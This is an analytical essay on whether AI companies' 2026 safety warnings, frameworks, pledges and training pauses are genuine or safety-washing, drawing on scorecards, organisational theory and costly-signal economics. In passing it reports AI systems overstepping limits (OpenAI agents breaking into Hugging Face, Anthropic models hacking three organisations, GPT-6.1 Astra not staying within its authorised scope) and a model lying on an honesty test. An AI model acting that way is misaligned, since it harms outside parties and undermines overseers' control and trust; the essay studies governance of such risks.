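On 11 September, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. This is some evidence against the claim that OpenAI issued its September warnings to sell shares.

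Safety may not have been Altman's only reason, though. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had reported in June that OpenAI was considering the same delay because Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. OpenAI had written that month that a listing "may be a while", since some things would be easier as a private company. A company that gives safety as the reason for a decision it was already leaning towards gets credit for caution it may not have shown. The order of events is therefore some evidence against Altman's explanation, but it is weak, because people often postpone things for several reasons at once, and the danger may have led OpenAI to settle on a delay it had only been considering for financial reasons.

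Ruling out a listing in 2026 did not remove OpenAI's commercial motive altogether, because it was still seeking money from private investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company had planned in September to raise $30 billion, and later reduced this to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected.

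In one version of the marketing theory, alarming claims attract investors because they make the technology look powerful. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests this about claims Anthropic published about a model it had not released. Anthropic's prospectus is a good test of the theory because Anthropic wrote it for investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus devoted about 94 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

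American law makes companies disclose the main risks to people who buy their shares, and shareholders can sue over what a company leaves out. The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing therefore doesn't show that the company thought fear would sell shares. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that companies commonly include a sprawling list.

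Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger. In his reading, it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect talk of catastrophe to attract shareholders. This counts against the theory that the warnings were meant to attract investors, but not against Marcus's version, that they were meant to calm an angry public.

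Mowshowitz's reading also points to better evidence of safety-washing than timing. If Anthropic told the public that the danger was grave and told investors that it was manageable, it gave at least one audience a misleading picture. A critic could check this by comparing the prospectus with *When AI builds itself*.

The condition Anthropic attached to its June proposal is more revealing than the proposal's date. Anthropic supported a pause only if no competitor would use it to get ahead, and Daily Sabah reported that this condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Anthropic could therefore make the offer with little risk of having to stop work before its listing. An honest company might insist on the same condition, but readers who remembered only the word "pause" would have thought the offer more generous than it was.

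### The Seoul deadline

It is sometimes public knowledge that a company wrote a document for an event. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published frameworks that month.

The three companies had publicly promised to publish safety policies by a deadline around the time of a summit. The publication date is therefore no evidence of safety-washing either way, since a sincere company and an insincere one would both have met the deadline, though the timing would look like a coordinated performance to someone who had never heard of the promise. Missing the deadline would have been more informative, because it would have meant breaking that promise. Deadlines like this one are also useful because a company without one can put off an awkward document indefinitely.

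### When timing is good evidence

Timing is much stronger evidence if the event changed what a company published. If executives held back a finished safety report until after a share sale because it contained a bad test result, the delay would show that they knew about the result and did not want investors to see it. Rushing can be equally strong evidence, for example if a company announces a framework at a summit before deciding who will carry it out. Outsiders would usually need internal messages or a former employee's testimony to establish either. Marcus, Rolfes and Loke, as quoted, offer neither kind of evidence about the warnings of 2026.

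Outsiders can more easily notice when a company drops a promise after the event has passed. xAI's framework is a documented case. The company had a draft to show by the Paris summit, and six months later it changed "would" to "may" without explanation. This is only moderately strong evidence of safety-washing, since people expect drafts to change. It would be stronger if xAI had weakened only the promises that attracted attention in Paris.

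Anthropic has now made a promise that critics can check in the same way. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei wrote that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his pledge not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Investors in the offering had already agreed to buy at $83 a share, so he can't have written this to persuade them. Eleven days later, he published his explanation of the delay in training the next model, so the company did not drop the promise as soon as it had the money.

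But the share sale is not entirely over. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely, and the co-founders and other large holders up to 365. The people who run Anthropic therefore have an unusually strong reason to protect its reputation and share price until about November 2027. Someone who thinks the warnings were marketing could predict now that Anthropic will weaken the pledge after that date. That prediction could be proven wrong, unlike the explanations of the June warnings.

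## Do the companies' actions contradict their documents?

A company's conduct can undercut a safety publication in two ways, both of which are forms of decoupling. The company may break its promises, or it may keep them all without much reducing the danger. Critics who allege safety-washing usually mean the first, but the second can happen even when everyone at the company is trying hard.

### Two kinds of decoupling

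Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. It also argues that managers protect this legitimacy by checking less closely whether the procedures affect daily work. The theory could easily apply to safety frameworks. Governments now expect a serious AI company to have one, so a company gains from publishing the document even if its engineers never open it.

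Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this gap policy–practice decoupling. They thought researchers had focused on it too much and overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. Suppose a company promises to test every model for help with bioweapons before release. If it skips the test, its practice departs from its policy. But the company could run the test every time and still protect nobody, because the test consists of exam questions that don't measure anything about laboratory work. An auditor who checked only whether the company ran the test would miss this gap between means and ends.

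In fields where nobody can easily tell whether an activity achieves its purpose, Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals. AI safety is such a field, since nobody yet knows which tests would show that a very capable model is safe.

A gap between an AI company's documents and its actions does not prove a motive. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap could be intentional or unplanned. A critic who finds an AI company breaking its own rules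 therefore still has to show whether the gap was intentional.

### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most systematic attempt to check AI companies' promises against their conduct. It covers 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as outside testing, protecting models from theft, and labelling AI-generated images.

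The researchers took 30 phrases word for word from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no question about whether a company had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

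The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 points). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, three earned two points, and none earned all three, so the remaining two must have earned one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%. The researchers give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits these scores.

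A zero does not mean that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing about it scores the same as one that doesn't guard them at all, and companies may have good security reasons to say nothing. The researchers acknowledge this but think companies could disclose more without helping thieves.

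High scores need similar caution. Fourteen companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies would want to advertise anyway. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

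The study's biggest limitation for investigating safety-washing is that the researchers used only what the companies had disclosed about themselves. They excluded leaks and press reports so that every company could control its own score. This is fair to the companies, but it rules out most of the evidence that would expose a hidden gap between policy and practice, so a company good at public relations would score well.

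The study also couldn't measure whether the promised steps reduced any danger. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on corporate social responsibility to move from this kind of check, on whether companies carry out their programmes, to studying what the programmes achieve.

The point for empowering trust and safety teams required published evidence that a company had such a team and that the team had enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not.

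### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

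No company did better than a C+. The four companies that appear in all three of the main scoring projects come out in a similar order each time, though the projects measured different things:

| Company | Wording of its framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Disclosed conduct on the White House commitments | Expert panel's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% | C |
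| Google DeepMind | 20% | 76.7% (all of Google) | C |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% | D+ |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure, but critics also accuse them of safety-washing more often than most companies. Both can be true because a company that makes more promises can earn more credit for them and also has more promises it could break.

A company can get a low grade on the index without being insincere. The French company Mistral came last with an F, partly because it had published no safety framework and its leaders played down the most serious dangers. Playing down those dangers may be reckless, but it is hardly pretending to worry about them.

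Some of the panel's findings do concern broken or weakened promises. Meta has a reasonable written policy for protecting whistleblowers, but the panel thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that forbids a former employee to criticise Meta, which is an example of policy–practice decoupling. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

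The index's broadest finding is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". According to the index, leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give the public reassurances that do not match their commercial conduct or positions on legislation, so stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

The grades are the informed opinion of people with strong views. One panel member founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction. A company could also keep all its promises and still get a poor grade. One of the 37 indicators, for example, is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which none of them had promised to do.

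### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks individual violations because averages can hide a single serious breach. The strongest example in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is xAI. The company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time.

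xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is arguably greater for such a model, because it acts with more independence. The rule, as she describes it, had no exception for coding. The timing here is also more informative than the timing of the 2026 warnings. With only a week between the two, xAI was almost certainly preparing the model while it finished the framework, so someone at the company could have known that it was about to break the rule. Perhaps the people who wrote the framework never spoke to the people who built the model, but a company that publishes a numerical limit should check its next product against it.

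The other two examples are less clear. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29, where few readers would find it, that they might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found no ambiguity.

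Google promised new evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance". In the same month, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, Google gave a false answer to a direct question, but the dates alone do not prove her suspicion.

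### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. Its purpose, as quoted by the technology newsletter Tech Brew, was to prevent "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date to the work, to be used over four years.

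*Fortune* reported that the team never got its 20%, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A later *New Yorker* investigation, relayed by Tech Brew, found that the team received only around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024, saying the company prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI later dissolved the team.

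The exact terms of the pledge explain only part of the gap. The pledge covered a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, which became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. But the total would have had to grow tenfold for that fifth to shrink to 2%, and twentyfold for it to shrink to 1%. OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded that much in the ten months before Leike left.

A better defence is that the pledge covered four years, and OpenAI might have planned to give the team more chips later because a new team could not have used so many at once. That defence became much weaker when OpenAI dissolved the team with most of the four years left, unless it gave the promised computing power to others doing the same research.

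OpenAI didn't dispute the figure in the replies Tech Brew relayed. Altman said that his "vibes" were at odds with much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

If the reported figures are right, OpenAI broke a specific promise about a quantity it could measure. The figures don't show that it was lying in July 2023, since its leaders may have meant the pledge and later decided to use the chips for products instead. But whoever allocated the chips knew how few the team was getting. If the company's leaders abandoned the pledge and let the public go on believing it, they were safety-washing from that point. Internal records of chip allocations and of what Leike's team requested would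 probably settle this.

Former employees might have exposed the gap between OpenAI's promises and its actions sooner if they had been free to speak. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the company had required departing staff since at least 2019 to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or lose shares they had already earned. The practice became public only after Kokotajlo refused to sign. The lack of complaints from former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises.

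The *New Yorker* also described an older promise that OpenAI may have made meaningless without changing its public text. In its charter, the company promised to stop competing with a rival that came close to building AGI safely first, and to help it instead. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his private notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

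If Amodei's notes are accurate, this is closer to safety-washing than the superalignment pledge is. Readers of the charter would have thought OpenAI could keep its promise, while OpenAI's executives knew another company could block it. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so his notes need support from the contract.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew its best-known promise, a commitment in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with METR, had given the general form of the promise in a report that readers quote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until the safeguards are in place.

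GovAI identifies two official justifications. The first is the argument about careless competitors, to which Anthropic added that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, explains the change in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give governments tested practices they could turn into law, and build agreement about the risks.

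By his account, the first goal was partly met. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments to cooperate on work most of them would otherwise have put off. He doubts this would have happened without the policy.

The next level of safeguards was far harder to reach. Most people understood it to require protecting the model's weights against government-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting models severely enough to have a similar effect.

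Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a pause would look like a false alarm.

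Karnofsky argues that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop. This created, in words that Gallagher quotes, "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise in a safety framework can make a system card less trustworthy, because the people who run the tests know that a bad result could force the company to stop. Having outsiders decide whether a model has reached a threshold would reduce that pressure while keeping the promise.

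Karnofsky also describes something close to means–ends decoupling. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this may have drawn effort away from routine security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. Anthropic was following its policy, but the policy may have directed effort to the wrong work, much as Bromley and Powell would predict.

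Critics in the comments mostly objected that Anthropic had broken people's expectations. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. A defender replied that the old text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that the company's freedom to change the text was a separate matter. The first critic answered that if "you can simply change the commitment any time", it is not a commitment.

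Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what. His own report on these commitments had included an escape clause for companies if a careless rival got close to overtaking them. The critic accepted that Karnofsky had been clear, and blamed what other employees had said. If the critic remembers those conversations correctly, the misleading claims were in private assurances more than in the policy, which had always reserved the company's right to revise it.

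Whether the published promise was ever safety-washing depends on when Anthropic's leaders stopped meaning it. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, writes that he had been pushing for the change "for about a year", so he was arguing against the pledge while it was still in force. This does not show that the company had given up on the pledge for that whole year. Employees often argue for changes their leaders haven't accepted, and in the same year Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards its policy required. A critic would need to know when the leadership agreed with Karnofsky and how soon afterwards it told the public.

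In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht warned, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". After the change, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty, though a reader of Zvi's post asked where he had said so beforehand. Hermle and Leicht based their forecast on commercial pressure, which affects sincere and insincere companies alike. Their correct forecast is therefore good evidence that voluntary promises are unreliable, but little evidence of whether Anthropic meant this one.

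Gallagher also raises a point that is harder for Anthropic to explain. Just before California's law took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, which defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. For a time, then, only Anthropic's vague promises were legally enforceable, while its detailed ones remained voluntary. A cautious lawyer could have recommended this to a sincere company. But anyone who had praised Anthropic for binding itself should have noticed that it chose not to when it could have made its detailed promises enforceable.

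### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks necessary.

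He objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He pointed to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

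Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. Zvi quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. Robinson called this a new need, since the company's systems had been much less dangerous even six months earlier.

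In these complaints, Robinson describes an organisation that is overconfident and moves too fast, whose leaders may well believe what they publish. He does not accuse OpenAI of deceit. In the passages quoted, he does not claim that it falsified a safety report, hid a test result from him or published a framework it did not intend to follow. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, he said that alignment was a scientific problem that nobody knew how to solve, and that the trouble was not that "we're not trying hard enough".

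His account fits means–ends decoupling better than a broken promise. OpenAI could hold every review its framework requires and publish an honest report with each model, and still release a dangerous one because nobody had planned for the way it would fail. Zvi, who calls Robinson the lead writer of the Astra system card, thinks the card is "screaming that things are horribly wrong". If Zvi is right, the card gave careful readers a true picture, and the fault would lie in what OpenAI did after reading it.

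Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, thinks companies should learn from experience what they can learn in no other way, but objects when they ship products with known flaws and learn nothing faster by doing so. Knowingly shipping a flaw is careless, but it is safety-washing only if the company also tells people that the flaw isn't there or is under control.

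OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying that it does not let its models outgrow its ability to manage and secure them, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. According to Mint, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. These measures might reduce failures, but they do not address his complaint that the company lacks people who have managed dangerous technology.

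Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, conceded more, calling the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and saying that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. He was speaking for himself, and openly admitting a weakness is the opposite of safety-washing. But if OpenAI's leaders now assure the public that the company is already careful enough, it will be harder for them to say they were unaware of the problem.

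## Do pauses and withheld models count against the charge?

OpenAI responded to Robinson's criticism by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. If a company does give up revenue to reduce a danger, that is better evidence of its sincerity than anything it could write. The evidence is weaker if a company that didn't care about safety would have done the same.

### Costly signals

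A costly signal is an act that shows a company is sincere because an insincere one would lose too much by imitating it. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 paper "Job Market Signaling". Spence supposed that employers cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them, and that able people find education easier.

In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more able worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the more able worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would raise either worker's pay by 1, but it would cost the less able worker 1.5 and the more able worker only 0.75, so only the more able worker gets it. Employers can then rely on the qualification as a sign of ability, even if the course taught her nothing useful.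 If they required only half a unit, both workers would get it, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if the insincere would lose more than they gain by it. Both kinds of company lose about the same amount of time and sales when they pause training, but a sincere company also values the reduction in danger. Let C be the loss from the pause, R the company's selfish gains from it, and S the value a sincere company puts on the added safety. An insincere company pauses if R is greater than C, and a sincere one if R + S is greater than C.

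Suppose a pause would improve any company's reputation by an amount worth $500 million, and a sincere company would value the added safety at another $400 million. If the pause costs $300 million, both sincere and insincere companies pause, and outsiders can't tell which is sincere. If it costs $700 million, only the sincere company pauses. If it costs $1 billion, neither does, so a company that refuses to pause may still be sincere.

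Outsiders rarely know these figures, but they have some idea of what affects them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. On the benefit side, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice when they heard this. He means this as a defence of the company's strategy, but it also shows that responsible conduct can benefit a company, even an insincere one.

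### What the companies gave up

| Act | Date in 2026 | Cost the company described | Did a published document require it? | Who can verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | "Great cost and delays", no figure | Only in part, if at all | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Not stated | Arguably | Anyone can see that the model is not on sale, but not why |
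| METR staff begin work inside Anthropic | Announced 15 October | Exposure of sensitive information | Amodei's September essay promised it | METR |
| Anthropic delays its next training run by at least six weeks | Announced 30 November | A substantial share of its lead | No | Anthropic |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before new models help build their successors | Announced 30 November | Not stated | No | Anthropic |

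OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to take on this continuing expense, since monitoring attracts far fewer headlines than a pause. However, outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the 20% figure.

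The Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development applies only to Critical models. In August, OpenAI was not yet sure that Astra was Critical, and it said its new approach went beyond the framework, so the pause looks at least partly voluntary. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That confirms the government heard about the plan, but not that anyone checked whether training had stopped.

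KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that OpenAI had planned an October release and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Releasing it might well have broken the framework's promise of sufficient safeguards, though OpenAI itself would have decided whether it did.

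Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January. According to Mathur, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei's promise to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied by January, and reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

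The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. This seriously weakens the delay as a signal, but the newsletter also gives the best reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently put off training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

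Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. According to the newsletter, this is suspicious, but both descriptions should apply to a costly signal. If the delay had cost nothing, Anthropic would have had no reason to list it among the risks to its business.

Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, and concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. It concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is also weak evidence of this because investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay and had probably allowed for it in the price.

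The 14-day wait sets research back much less than it sounds. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it to make future models more capable, but its researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model speeds up research by 10%, Anthropic loses 10% of two weeks' work, or about a day and a half. If a new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose two full weeks' work.

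An insincere company could therefore adopt the rule now without giving up much, and would be tempted to drop it when AI began to speed up research dramatically, which is the situation the rule is meant for. Keeping it then would be good evidence of sincerity if outsiders could check that the company was following it. The rule exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but the essay does not say that one does.

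By comparison, OpenAI said in a statement the same day that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the statement, which set no threshold or timeline. It may be sincere, but an insincere company could have published it too, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing by publishing it.

### Other reasons to stop

Each cynical explanation of a pause names a different selfish gain, and so a different reason why R might exceed C.

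A company may stop work on a model to limit its legal liability. If that were its only motive, it would stop work that could soon injure someone and put as little as possible in writing about what had gone wrong. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first of these predictions well. OpenAI had test results showing that the model exceeded its authority, and anyone the model later harmed could have cited them. Customers would not want such a model either, so a company that cared only about profit would also have reason to shelve it, just as a carmaker would not sell a car it knew had faulty brakes. The shelving is therefore only weak evidence of sincerity.

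A wish to limit liability explains OpenAI's August announcement less well, because in it the company admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A lawyer whose only aim was to limit liability would surely have cut that sentence. Anthropic's delay is also hard to explain this way, because a model that the company has not started to train cannot hurt anyone yet.

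A company may also stop because an incident has embarrassed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, linked OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI gave as one of its two reasons, along with Astra's possible Critical rating. But a sincere company would also stop after an incident, because it had just learned that its precautions were inadequate. A company that stopped out of embarrassment would relax its restrictions once the press lost interest, whether or not it had fixed the problem. The stricter controls OpenAI introduced in August would be a fair test, if an outside evaluator could see whether they were still running a year later.

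According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. Critics may doubt this because Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the essay also came weeks after an independent group's findings about the company. The group, METR, reported on 5 November that Anthropic's development was speeding up. The headlines about that report can't have caused the delay, because the prospectus had mentioned the delay ten days earlier. But Anthropic could have guessed what METR would find, because METR had been examining its data since August.

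The third explanation is that a pause advertises how powerful the product is. A company with this motive would publicize both what its model can do and the restrictions on it. Anthropic's treatment of its model Mythos is a plausible example. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public when it announced the model in April 2026. In October, Amodei wrote that by holding it back from February to June, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Advertising can explain the announcement, but not why Anthropic would hold the model back for two months before telling anyone. Those two months may have set the company back less than Amodei implied, though, since any company needs time to prepare a release.

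The advertising theory fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because a model that does not stay within its authorised scope is unreliable. OpenAI's August warning about Astra's cyber abilities is easier to read as a boast, since "too good at hacking" might impress a buyer.

If pauses are mainly for show, a company will probably also ask governments for less in private than in public. Tech Trenches describes a draft law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. The draft would have let a judge stop a model only if the Commerce Department asked and the model was about to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or gravely injure over 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed letting regulators block dangerous models and letting states go further.

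The difference between the two proposals is better evidence for the cynical view than the delay is. But a company can change its position in six weeks, and two days after the Politico report an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state rules, so its next draft will be more informative than the essay.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Giving outsiders access to a company's internal records is closer to Spence's example than a pause is. Such access is riskier for a company whose records contradict its public claims, just as education in that example is harder for one type of worker than for another.

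Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public but may not reveal the redacted material.

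Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. This looks bad, but it also suggests that the access is a real concession, since companies don't usually bargain when they have nothing to lose.

The arrangement has limits. Anthropic chose its own evaluator. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", although he would rather have them there than not (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Zvi thinks the companies are not providing the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

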